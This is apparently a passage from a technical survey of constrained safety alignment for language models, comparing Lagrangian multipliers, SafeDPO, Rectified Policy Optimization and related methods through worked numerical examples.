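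In the experiments, λ was either fixed or adjusted with a cost model instead of human labels. The fixed version ran on a single GPU and did about as well as a variant of SACPO that merges models, but worse than Beaver-v3. The adaptive version was very sensitive to its limit. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the average reward from −9.96 to −4.26 and the average cost from 3.05 to 4.54. On the same test set, the fixed version at λ = 3 had a reward of 0.14 and a cost of −10.60, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the adaptive version was better. The helpfulness stage seems to have contributed little, since training π_r on 1% of the comparisons, about 270 pairs, lowered the final reward only from 0.14 to −0.69.

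SafeDPO has a different target, the reward posterior conditioned on safety. Kim and colleagues derive it by setting the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. A safe response is then preferred to an unsafe one with certainty, so safety labels alone determine which pairs need their preference order swapped. SafeDPO also discards any pair in which both responses are unsafe. The conditioned distribution minimizes the ordinary DPO loss on the remaining pairs. The method needs no λ and trains only one network, but it requires the reference model to give safe responses to every prompt with at least some minimum probability.

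Swapping the pairs makes a large difference. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, DPO on helpfulness alone gave harmless responses 14.5% of the time. Removing every pair with an unsafe winner raised this only to 26.5%, while SafeDPO reached 100%. Much of the useful information was in the pairs that a simple filter discards, just as it can be in the rejected responses that an M-step ignores. SafeDPO still discards more than four-fifths of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, going by the labels in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*.

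SafeDPO can also add a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so that training separates them more strongly. *BSO* describes the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective, while Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the optimum unchanged. Both can be true because the ideal log ratio for such a pair is infinite, so a finite margin makes no difference at the optimum, but real training stops long before that and the margin affects where it stops. Safety stayed high for margins from 0 to 20, and helpfulness fell at 50. Across models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, a cost model classified between 95.5% and 97.9% of responses as safe.

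### When a safe target gives an unsafe model

Matching the target exactly requires a network that can represent it. Suppose two equally common prompts differ only in a detail that the network hasn't learned to detect, so it must assign the same response probabilities to both. A risky response has a cost of +10 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. The alternative has a cost of 0 on both, and the limit on average cost is 0.

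A target that uses the risky response only on the second prompt has an average cost of −0.5, which is within the limit. The maximum-likelihood fit averages the target's probabilities over the two prompts, so it uses the risky response half the time on both. This gives a cost of 5 on the first prompt and −0.5 on the second, for an average of 2.25. CVPO's bound on the cost after an M-step doesn't rule this out, because the bound applies only to a small update from a policy that already meets the limit.

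Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reference model gives both responses equal probability, their rewards are equal and β = 1. The average costs are then:

| λ | Target | Maximum-likelihood fit | Policy-gradient fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.28 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.37 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.44 | 1.98 | 0.00 |
| Very large | −0.50 | 2.25 | 0 |

A higher λ makes the risky response more attractive on the second prompt, where its cost is negative, and the maximum-likelihood fit transfers half of that increase to the first prompt. Beyond a certain point, a stricter penalty therefore makes the fitted model more harmful. A policy gradient penalizes the responses the network actually gives, so the cost of 10 on the first prompt outweighs the −1 on the second.

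The policy gradient still fails to meet the limit if λ is computed from the target alone. Solving the dual before training would give λ = 0.28. With that value, the target meets the limit exactly, but neither fitted model does. The developer has to measure the trained model's cost and adjust λ until the model meets the limit, as Safe RLHF does.

Repeating the whole expectation-maximization cycle gradually reduces variety, but it can also correct a bad fit. If each fitted model becomes the prior for a new target with an average cost of 0, the maximum-likelihood fit's cost falls from 1.41 to 0.91 and then 0.60.

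A large network can distinguish most prompts, so gaps in practice should be smaller than in this example. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues found that most of the trained models had costs close to those predicted from their targets.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) bound the loss that comes from the network's limits in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. Their method alternates between maximizing the Lagrangian over the network's weights and adjusting λ. The bounds depend on a parametrization gap ν, which measures how far the network falls short of representing every distribution. The best dual value for the network differs from the true constrained optimum by an amount of order ν. The errors in reward and in the constraint can be larger, of order √ν, so halving the bound on them requires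 a network with a quarter of the gap.

The analysis also assumes that the dual function is strongly convex, which fails when responses to the same prompt hardly differ in cost. The analysis supports adjusting λ during training, but its guarantee is hard to quantify because ν is hard to measure for a real language model.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test the full constrained expectation-maximization update on a language model. Such a test would solve for λ, weight sampled responses by exp((r − λc)/β), fit the network by maximum likelihood and compare the fitted model's cost with the cost limit. EMPG and the work on negative feedback have no cost limit. C-DPO, SACPO, primal-dual DPO and SafeDPO have a safety constraint, but they fit the network with preference losses.

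In the closest precedent, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 towards an exponentially weighted target by minimizing the forward KL. They used no reward model, and their features were topics and gender rather than harm. Although the target distribution satisfied the constraint on the share of biographies about women, the trained model fell well short of it. Either incomplete training or the network's limits could explain the shortfall.

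A direct test should be fairly easy to run, because the kind of scored samples that Huang, Li and colleagues used to solve for λ would also supply the weights. The remaining steps are ordinary fine-tuning and then measuring the constraint cost on new prompts.

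## How the multiplier sets the price of safety in reward

Suppose a developer trains a language model under a limit of 0 on average cost, and the model matches its target perfectly. In the running example, 36.4% of its responses are then hazardous. A second developer sets no limit but weighs one unit of harm as heavily as 0.637 units of helpfulness. This developer subtracts 0.637 times the cost from every reward, trains with the usual KL penalty, and gets the same model.

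The two models match because the constrained target, π₀ exp((r − λc)/β) / Z, is also the ordinary posterior for the single reward r − λc. Latham and Moharrami note that the constrained problem has only one optimal policy, so both approaches must reach the same optimum. The models match only if λ is right for the chosen cost limit, as *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* points out, but every other λ is right for some other limit. A developer who chose λ = 1 by personal preference would get a model with an average cost of −0.71, the same model as someone who had set the limit at −0.71.

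The log ratios of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's are −0.77 for the refusal, 0.59 for the careful answer and −0.32 for the hazardous one. At β = 1, each equals the net score r − λc minus a constant, so comparing the two models can't separate the contribution of helpfulness from that of harm.

In a toy problem from Li and colleagues, a model chooses between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and a constraint allows it to choose the better one at most 30% of the time. The reference model already chooses it exactly 30% of the time and is the best permitted policy. At the optimal λ of 1, both responses have the same net score, so the update changes nothing. Without the constraint, at their β of 0.05, the model would almost always choose the better response. The constraint therefore lowers the average reward from about 1 to 0.3, but comparing the posterior with the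 reference model would not reveal this loss, because the two are identical.

### When the prompts, β or the rewards change

The two developers part ways as soon as something changes. The first solves for λ again, while the second keeps it at 0.637.

| Change | New λ under the limit | Hazardous answers under the limit | Average cost with λ fixed | Hazardous answers with λ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
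| None | 0.64 | 36.4% | 0 | 36.4% |
| Every reward doubles | 1.05 | 34.1% | 0.91 | 64.0% |
| β falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.52 | 34.1% | −0.42 | 20.5% |
| Prompts that draw 70% hazardous answers from the reference model | 0.89 | 36.3% | 0.61 | 55.5% |

With the cost limit in place, doubling the rewards and halving β lead to the same policy. The policy depends on the rewards only through the ratio r/β, which doubles either way, and the developer adjusts the weight on cost, λ/β, to whatever the limit requires. That weight rises to 1.05 in both cases, although λ itself rises when the rewards are doubled and falls when β is halved.

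With λ fixed, doubling the rewards makes the penalty for harm smaller relative to the reward for helpfulness, so hazardous answers become more common. Halving β, by contrast, strengthens the reward and the penalty equally, which concentrates probability on the careful answer because it has the highest net score.

The fixed penalty can be reasonable. If a developer has a genuine exchange rate between harm and help, and help really becomes twice as valuable, the developer should accept more harm. But if the rewards doubled only because a colleague retrained the reward model, the developer has unintentionally halved the penalty on harm relative to the reward.

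### The shadow price

Economists call λ a shadow price, the rate at which the best attainable result improves as a limit loosens. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes λ as a shadow price for harmfulness. In its experiments, setting λ below the calibrated value violated the limit, and the same happened with a larger model of 8 billion parameters.

To see why λ is a price, write V(d) for the best value of the objective at limit d. By strong duality, this is the minimum over λ of the dual function g(λ) = λd + β E[log Z(x, λ)]. A small change in d also moves the best λ, but at a minimum a small move in λ has no first-order effect on g. Only the term λd matters, so

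dV/dd = λ

In the running example, raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 raises the best value from 2.043 to 2.105. The gain is 0.062, close to 0.1 × 0.637.

The multiplier λ measures how much the full objective, reward minus the KL penalty, rises per unit of extra cost allowed. At β = 1 it is 0.63. Higher average reward accounts for 0.46 of this, and the other 0.17 comes from a smaller KL penalty, because a looser limit lets the policy stay closer to the reference model. Replacing a careful answer with a hazardous one gains 1 unit of reward and adds 3 units of cost, so the rate based on the scores alone is one third. λ falls to that rate as β shrinks towards zero, and it is 0.77 at β = 2. Much of λ at β = 1 therefore comes from the KL penalty for moving the model, rather than from helpfulness lost to safety.

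λ is also a marginal price, for the next small change only. Without a limit the average cost is 1.40, and the first reductions from there are almost free. Bringing it down to 0 lowers the objective by 0.48 in total, although multiplying the final price by the whole reduction would suggest 0.89. Going further gets expensive. At a limit of −1 the price is 1.25, about twice as high as at 0. In LARA's tests on Llama, the last small tightening of the limit that could be met multiplied λ by ten.

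### How labelers' mistakes change the price

The multiplier sets how much reward to trade for safety, but what a unit of reward means depends, under the Bradley-Terry formula, on how consistently labelers choose. When labelers make more careless mistakes, their choices between two responses split closer to 50/50, and a reward model fitted to those choices assigns the responses a smaller difference in reward.

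Suppose a noisier group of labelers prefers the hazardous answer to the careful one 62% of the time instead of 73%, and the careful answer to the refusal 73% instead of 88%. The fitted rewards for the refusal, the careful answer and the hazardous answer are then 0, 1 and 1.5, half their previous values, and the λ that meets the same limit falls from 0.64 to 0.39. A more consistent group, with preferences of 88% and 98%, would double the rewards and raise λ to 1.05. The responses and the harm they do are the same in all three cases, so better training for labelers would make safety appear to require giving up more reward. If labelers never disagreed, the fitted gaps would grow without bound, and λ would have no natural limit either.

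The unit of cost has the same weakness. Developers can remove the dependence on noise by rescaling rewards to a standard deviation of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, but the price then depends on which responses they used to measure the spread.

### Normalizing within a group

Many developers rescale scores continually during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The results determine which responses training makes more probable, without a separate network to estimate values. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a multiplier under this procedure.

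The obvious method is to form r − λc first and normalize the result:

advantage = [(r − average r) − λ(c − average c)] / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of r − λc within the group, so it depends on λ. If reward and cost are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, then σ = √(1 + 9λ²). The weights on one unit of reward and one unit of cost are 1/σ and λ/σ:

| λ | σ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
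|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 6.08 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 30.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Doubling λ from 1 to 2 barely changes the weight on cost but halves the weight on reward. The weight on cost can't exceed one third, however high λ goes. Girgis and colleagues prove more generally that raising one multiplier also changes the weight on the reward and on every other constraint, by amounts that depend on how the scores vary together in that group.

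The ratio of the two weights is still λ, so within a group, reward and safety trade off exactly as the developer intended. But dividing by σ changes the size of the group's update relative to those from other prompts and to the KL penalty. GRPO applies that penalty outside the normalized score, so dividing by σ has the same effect as multiplying β by σ. In the table, raising λ from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the pull towards the reference model. Safe RLHF's division by 1 + λ has a similar side effect.

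Girgis and colleagues propose normalizing reward and cost separately, then subtracting λ times the normalized cost. Doubling λ now doubles the weight on cost and leaves the weight on reward alone. (In their own version the weights must sum to one, so some competition remains, and the price of a constraint is its multiplier divided by the weight on reward.)

Normalizing reward and cost separately changes the meaning of λ, which now sets how many standard deviations of reward offset one standard deviation of cost. If the standard deviation is 1 for reward and 3 for cost, λ = 1 subtracts a third of a unit of reward for each unit of cost. If the standard deviation of cost is only 0.1 on another prompt, the same λ subtracts ten units. Meeting a limit on average cost with the least loss of reward requires the same trade-off between reward and cost on every prompt, so separate normalization probably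 gives up some reward unnecessarily. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't preserve the original objective exactly, but defend it as more stable.

They first tested both versions in a 10-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. The limit on each kind of violation was 1%. With separate normalization, the violation rates rose towards the limit as the agent learned to use its allowance, and training was more consistent across five random seeds. With combined normalization, violations fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small.

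In another test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 kept the agent almost entirely off the lava under combined normalization, probably because the reward was all or nothing. When every attempt in a group reaches the goal, only the cost varies, and dividing by its small spread makes even a tiny penalty count as much as a large one.

Their other tests used larger models. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned routes for a car, with a target of 99% compliance with each of three rules: avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. Language models of three sizes also solved school mathematics problems, with short answers as the reward and correctness as one of the constraints. The last column below shows PPO with an adaptive multiplier, which needs a value network.

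| Test | Combined | Separate | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Correct answers, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers, 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| Correct answers, 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

Separate normalization beat combined normalization in every row, but it didn't always beat PPO. On real scenes, the car stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time with separate normalization and 88.7% with combined, so both missed the 99% target. The largest mathematics model averaged 120 tokens per answer with combined normalization and 257 with separate, so combined normalization favored brevity at the expense of correctness. In the grid, it had instead enforced the constraints far more strictly than the limits required. In both cases, the learned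 multiplier didn't predict how strongly training would enforce the constraint.

All these constraints are yes-or-no rules that a program can check, so the results may not carry over to a learned score for harm. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms inside a video model of the world, comes a little closer because it uses a network to predict unwanted contact with obstacles. It also adopts separate normalization. On one set of tasks, its collision-free success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method, but the competing methods differ in much more than normalization, so the gain can't be credited to that choice. SafeDojo also sets β to zero, which leaves λ as a price but removes the prior and therefore the Bayesian posterior.

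### Multipliers that keep moving

Reading λ as a price assumes that it settles, but in practice it often swings up and down. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The policy breaks the limit if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if it reacts too strongly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as widely recognized even with a single multiplier, and finds that it gets worse when a network outputs a separate multiplier for each state.

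In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, the adaptive run lasted only 20 training steps, and λ was falling again after an early rise. Because λ may not have settled by the end of the run, its final value may not be the shadow price.

Li and colleagues trace the swings to the structure of the problem. In the simplest case, one player adjusts x to raise the product xy while the other adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each round moves them about 0.5% farther from the solution, so they spiral outwards. In RLHF, the KL penalty damps the policy's side of this motion, but nothing damps the multiplier's. The ordinary method kept oscillating around the solution when Li and colleagues ran it on their two-response problem with large steps of 0.6.

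Their remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates the next step. In the language-model version, the multiplier responds to 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of gₜ, where gₜ is the current gap between cost and limit. When these updates are summed over many steps, most of the extra terms cancel, leaving the total of all gaps so far with the latest counted twice. The multiplier therefore responds immediately to the current violation while still accounting for past ones. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel had added the same kind of term in 2020, borrowing it from the PID controllers used in thermostats and cruise control.

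Li and colleagues prove that, for an idealized policy that can represent any distribution, a bound on the distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor each round. The result applies to the final policy, not only to the average over training. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a region around the optimum, whose size depends on the estimation errors.

They then trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and afterwards scored higher on reward and safety than the ordinary version, which became less safe during training. But they had chosen large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment shows that optimistic updates tolerate poor settings, not that they outperform a well-tuned multiplier.

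*Certifiable Safe RLHF* removes the moving multiplier altogether. Its objective, before the usual KL penalty, is

E[r(x, y)] − λ max(E[c(x, y)] − d, 0)

with λ fixed. Despite the fixed weight, this behaves like a limit rather than an exchange rate, because the model gains nothing by going below d. In the running example, an ordinary penalty with λ = 1 gives an average cost of −0.71, while the one-sided penalty gives exactly 0. Any weight above the shadow price of 0.637 has the same optimum. The paper's own theorem is much more demanding, and would require a weight of at least 30 to keep the excess cost below 0.1.

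The weight still has to exceed the shadow price, which the developer doesn't know in advance. If every reward doubled, the shadow price would rise to 1.05, so a weight of 1 would be too small and the average cost would settle at 0.10. The penalty also switches on and off as the cost crosses the limit, which could make training jumpy. With the original rewards, small steps and a weight of 1, the penalty would have to be on about 64% of the time, so a developer could estimate the shadow price by logging how often it is on.

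On 1,172 prompts, human judges found the new model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model 602 times and less helpful 503 times. They found it more harmless 677 times and less harmless 455 times. The new model also used a different cost model, a classifier trained on 2,500 labeled responses, so these results don't show whether the penalty or the classifier caused the improvement.

### What a developer would have to report

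A defender of the inference reading can reply that it hides nothing, provided the developer publishes λ, β and the resulting average cost. As far as the algebra goes, this is right. Anyone who also has the two models and the cost scores can recover the rewards, up to a constant for each prompt:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λc(x, y) + constant

The reply still falls short, because the developer with a limit and the developer with an exchange rate would publish the same three numbers: 0.637, 1 and 0. Readers also need to know what the developer will do when the prompts or the scores change. For the running example, a fuller report might contain the following:

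| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Rule | Limit of 0 on average cost, with λ recalculated after any change |
| λ and β | 0.64 and 1, with no normalization of scores |
| Unit of reward | A gap of 1 means a 73% preference |
| Average cost | 0, compared with 1.40 without the limit |
| Average reward | 2.18, compared with 2.77 without the limit |
| KL from the reference model | 0.14, compared with 0.25 without the limit |
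| λ at other limits | 0.50 at a limit of 0.34, and 1.00 at −0.71 |

For a real model, the developer would add the prompts used, the cost measured after training and the range of λ over the final steps.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* gives the closest published example, a list of λ values and cost reductions. It doesn't include rewards, but λ is the amount the objective falls per unit of further cost reduction, so we can estimate the total fall by multiplying each further reduction by the average λ over that interval. After the first 0.09 units of predicted cost reduction, the next 2.7 units lower the objective by about 1.5. The last 0.85 units, between λ = 1.25 and λ = 2, lower it by about 1.4.

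## How an average cost limit lets safe responses offset unsafe ones

A developer can publish the multiplier and the average cost without revealing how often the model does harm. In the running example, a model that exactly meets its limit of 0 gives hazardous answers 36.4% of the time, because the negative costs of its refusals and careful answers offset the positive costs of its hazardous ones.

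Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which is within the limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. They call such a model "expected safe" and reserve "critically safe" for a model whose every response has a cost of 0 or less.

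In their example, safe responses to one prompt offset unsafe responses to another, while in the running example the responses are to the same prompt. When responses to different prompts can offset each other, the result depends on the mix of prompts. If a developer adds cooking questions whose answers have a cost of −10, the average cost falls without any other response becoming safer, and training can then allow more hazardous answers to other prompts.

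### Negative costs

An average limit means more for a robot. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, each violation costs 1 and everything else costs 0, so good behaviour at one moment can't cancel a collision at another. Markov's inequality turns this into a guarantee. If a cost C is never negative, then for any positive number a

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

A robot that averages at most 20 violations per episode can therefore have 100 or more in at most 20% of episodes.

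The inequality fails when costs can be negative. If no cost is below −m, we can repair it by adding m to every cost, but the bound is then weak. Under a limit of 0 it becomes

P(c ≥ a) ≤ m / (a + m)

In the running example, m and a are both 2, so up to half of the responses could be hazardous. A model that refused the rest of the time would reach that bound. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* assumes that costs lie between −C and C for some constant C. Unsafe responses can have costs barely above zero, and for those the bound is close to 100%.

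How far below zero the safe responses score also matters. Suppose the cost model gave refusals −6 instead of −2. No response would change from safe to unsafe, but solving for λ again gives a different policy:

| Cost of a refusal | λ | Refusal | Careful | Hazardous | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.64 | 9.3% | 54.3% | 36.4% | 2.18 |
| −6 | 0.31 | 13.3% | 31.2% | 55.5% | 2.29 |

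Each refusal now offsets three hazardous answers instead of one, so the model produces more of both and fewer careful answers.

Better labeling could lower a refusal's cost from −2 to −6. Because a cost behaves like the log-odds of an unsafe label, this drop means only 0.25% of crowdworkers would call the refusal unsafe, instead of 12%. If more crowdworkers agreed that refusals are safe, a model trained under the same limit would give more hazardous answers.

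### Penalizing only the positive part

Peng and colleagues remove the credit for safe responses. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost with its positive part, c⁺ = max(c, 0), and maximizes

E[r(x, y) − λc⁺(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Every safe response now has a cost of zero, however low its original score. The average of c⁺ is zero only if the model never gives an unsafe response, so a limit of 0 on this average constrains every response individually. Rescoring the refusal in the running example has no effect. A heavy penalty doesn't favour refusals either. At λ = 5, an ordinary penalty would make the model refuse 93% of the time, while the rectified penalty gives 8.3% refusals and 91.7% careful answers.

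*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies its one-sided penalty to the average cost, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones before the penalty is calculated. Its cost model limits this offsetting by scoring every response between 0 and 1. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as unsafe, a limit of 0.05 on the average cost allows at most 10% of responses to be unsafe, by Markov's inequality.

In RePO, λ rises after each batch in proportion to the batch's average c⁺. Since that average can't be negative, λ never falls, and Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for one model and 80 for another. They train the model on reward alone for safe responses and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for unsafe ones. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the weight on cost below 1, so once λ is high, raising it further mainly removes the remaining incentive to make unsafe responses helpful.

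### What Rectified Policy Optimization achieved

The clearest demonstration of safety compensation used prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not improve safety further, while RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses. In the supplementary runs, about a third of each batch was still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with a few responses under RePO.

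Peng and colleagues then compared finished models. They used the published Safe RLHF and SACPO versions of Alpaca-7B and trained the Llama3.2-3B versions themselves.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
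| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF's average cost was almost 7 below the limit of 0, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. Even an average well below the limit was therefore a poor indicator of the share of unsafe responses.

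The cost model that graded these responses also supplied RePO's training signal, so the scores of 96.08% and 91.46% probably overstate its performance. Scores from GPT-4o are lower throughout, partly because most of the prompts it graded came from other, deliberately hazardous test sets. GPT-4o also reversed the order of Safe RLHF and SACPO on Alpaca-7B. But it ranked RePO first on both models, by 12.5 points on Alpaca-7B and 22.7 on Llama3.2-3B, which suggests a real improvement.

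It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from rectification. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation of rectification alone. But on Llama3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high, and its settings include a scaling factor of 0.05 on reward that isn't listed for Safe RLHF. A smaller weight on reward would make a model safer under either method.

### Why a strict limit has no finite multiplier

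When average c⁺ is limited to 0, Slater's condition fails because no policy can average less than 0, not even one that always refuses. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid the usual primal-dual method, and they expect strong duality to fail.

In the running example strong duality survives, but no finite λ is optimal. With the rectified cost, the dual function at β = 1 is

g(λ) = log(0.2 + 2.22 + 10.04e^(−2λ))

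As λ grows, the dual function falls towards log 2.42 = 0.88 but never reaches it. This limit is the best objective value a policy can achieve without giving hazardous answers. The share of hazardous answers is 36.0% at λ = 1, 7.1% at λ = 2 and 0.02% at λ = 5. As λ tends to infinity, the target becomes the reward posterior conditioned on safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* restricts its search for λ to a finite interval, partly because the minimum may not occur at any finite value.

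The strict version of the constrained update is therefore ordinary conditioning, which the update approaches as the penalty λ grows. It gets there quickly here. Once hazardous answers are rare, raising λ by about 1.15 cuts their share tenfold, so a cap of 15 on λ is generous in theory. The objective falls from 2.04 under the average limit to 0.88 under the strict one, and the average reward falls from 2.18 to 1.83.

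### Stronger statements about the average

Some methods still use an average but try to make it more reliable. Chittepu and colleagues' 2025 high-confidence method tests a trained model on separate prompts and uses Student's t-test to compute an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. This guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit.

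The guarantee accounts for sampling error but does not prevent safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. In the running example, a model could have an average cost of −0.1 even if a third of its responses were hazardous. With 4,000 test prompts, the margin for sampling error is only about 0.03, so this model would almost certainly pass. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, but acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to evade detection.

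In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. They rank each model's responses from lowest to highest cost and compare the two lists position by position. If the new model's cost is no higher at any position, its costs are stochastically smaller, meaning they exceed any given threshold no more often than the reference model's do. The new model therefore can't lower its average cost while producing high-cost responses more often. But the guarantee is relative, so if the reference model is hazardous half the time, the new model could be too.

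The paper's actual constraint is weaker than this. It adds up the improvements at all positions and requires the total to reach a minimum κ, but doesn't subtract the losses at positions where the new model is worse. Suppose a new model in the running example refuses 45% of the time and gives hazardous answers the other 55%. Compared with the reference model, it improves by 1 unit over a quarter of the list, a total of 0.25, and gets worse by 3 units over a twentieth, a total of 0.15. It passes at κ = 0.25, although hazardous answers have risen from 50% to 55%. The paper acknowledges this and reports that such reversals typically shrink towards zero during training.

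A developer can also give more weight to the responses with the highest costs. One version counts only the worst responses, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). With Qwen2.5-3B and three random seeds, the cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. But the CVaR version was less helpful, earning a higher reward than Safe RLHF on fewer than half of the prompts. Three other weightings reached about 96% at roughly equal helpfulness. The unweighted version reached 92%, so replacing the average with a comparison of distributions didn't improve safety by itself.

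On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version better than Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time and worse 24.9% of the time. The rest were ties. The win rate varied by 7.8 points between seeds, so this difference could be due to chance. An exponential weighting had a larger margin, with 28.0% wins and 19.9% losses.

### Limits on each response or each state

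Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to guarantee that every response is safe. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget and subtracts costs from it as the model writes. If the budget runs out, the response receives a penalty that is infinite in theory and very large in practice. The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among possible continuations, using a small network to predict which will stay within budget.

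The proof assumes that costs are never negative, because a negative cost for a reassuring final paragraph could cancel the cost of dangerous instructions earlier in the response. Ji and colleagues consider this assumption natural, but their experiments use the cost model of Dai and colleagues, which can give negative scores. The proof would apply to those scores only if the negative ones were set to zero.

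Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy for the penalized problem has a finite expected penalty, it stays within budget with probability 1. The theorem applies to an ideal search, whereas a real search examines a limited number of continuations. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's responses within a budget of 10, and 100% of those from Beaver-v3, which was already safe. InferenceGuard adds time to every response. They leave jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

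For control tasks, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to give each state its own multiplier. A single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious where the danger is low and too lax where it is high. With separate multipliers, the value can be near zero on an empty road and large beside a cliff. The paper's formulation can use a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, in which case the constraint holds in a state only if the policy stays safe from then on.

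This approach makes training unstable. The network may penalize safe states that resemble nearby hazards, and may stop penalizing a dangerous state once the policy no longer visits it. The proposed remedy adds a quadratic penalty, which takes effect as soon as a violation occurs, and trains the network to match a target value for each multiplier. The paper reports better safety and higher returns than existing methods, but on control problems rather than language models.

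For a model that writes one response, the state is the prompt, so separate multipliers would mean one for each prompt. They would fix the two-prompt example of Peng and colleagues, where a safe response to one prompt offsets an unsafe response to the other. They would not change the running example, which has only one prompt. Its multiplier would still be 0.637 and 36.4% of the responses would still be hazardous, unless the developer also removed the negative costs.

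### Finding rare bad responses

A penalty on unsafe responses works only if training encounters them. A response with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 7,800 batches of 128, so it would almost never receive a direct correction. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, use inference to look for such responses. Their method, RePULSe, reverses the sign of the reward in the usual target:

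σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp(−k r(x, y))

Here k sets how heavily the target weights bad responses. With a cost model, the corresponding factor would be exp(kc). At k = 5, a hazardous answer that the model in the running example gave one time in a thousand would make up more than 99.9% of this distribution.

Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to sample responses from this target, using the forward KL because they want it to cover many kinds of bad response. They reweight its samples to correct for its errors, then train the main model to make the sampled responses less probable while also training it on reward as usual.

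In a small test, a model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let Zhao and colleagues calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary training reduced that probability quickly at first but little after that, while RePULSe kept lowering it with almost the same average reward. With models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe gave a better balance between average performance and rare bad responses. It also seemed to resist an automated attack better, though that test used only ten prompts.

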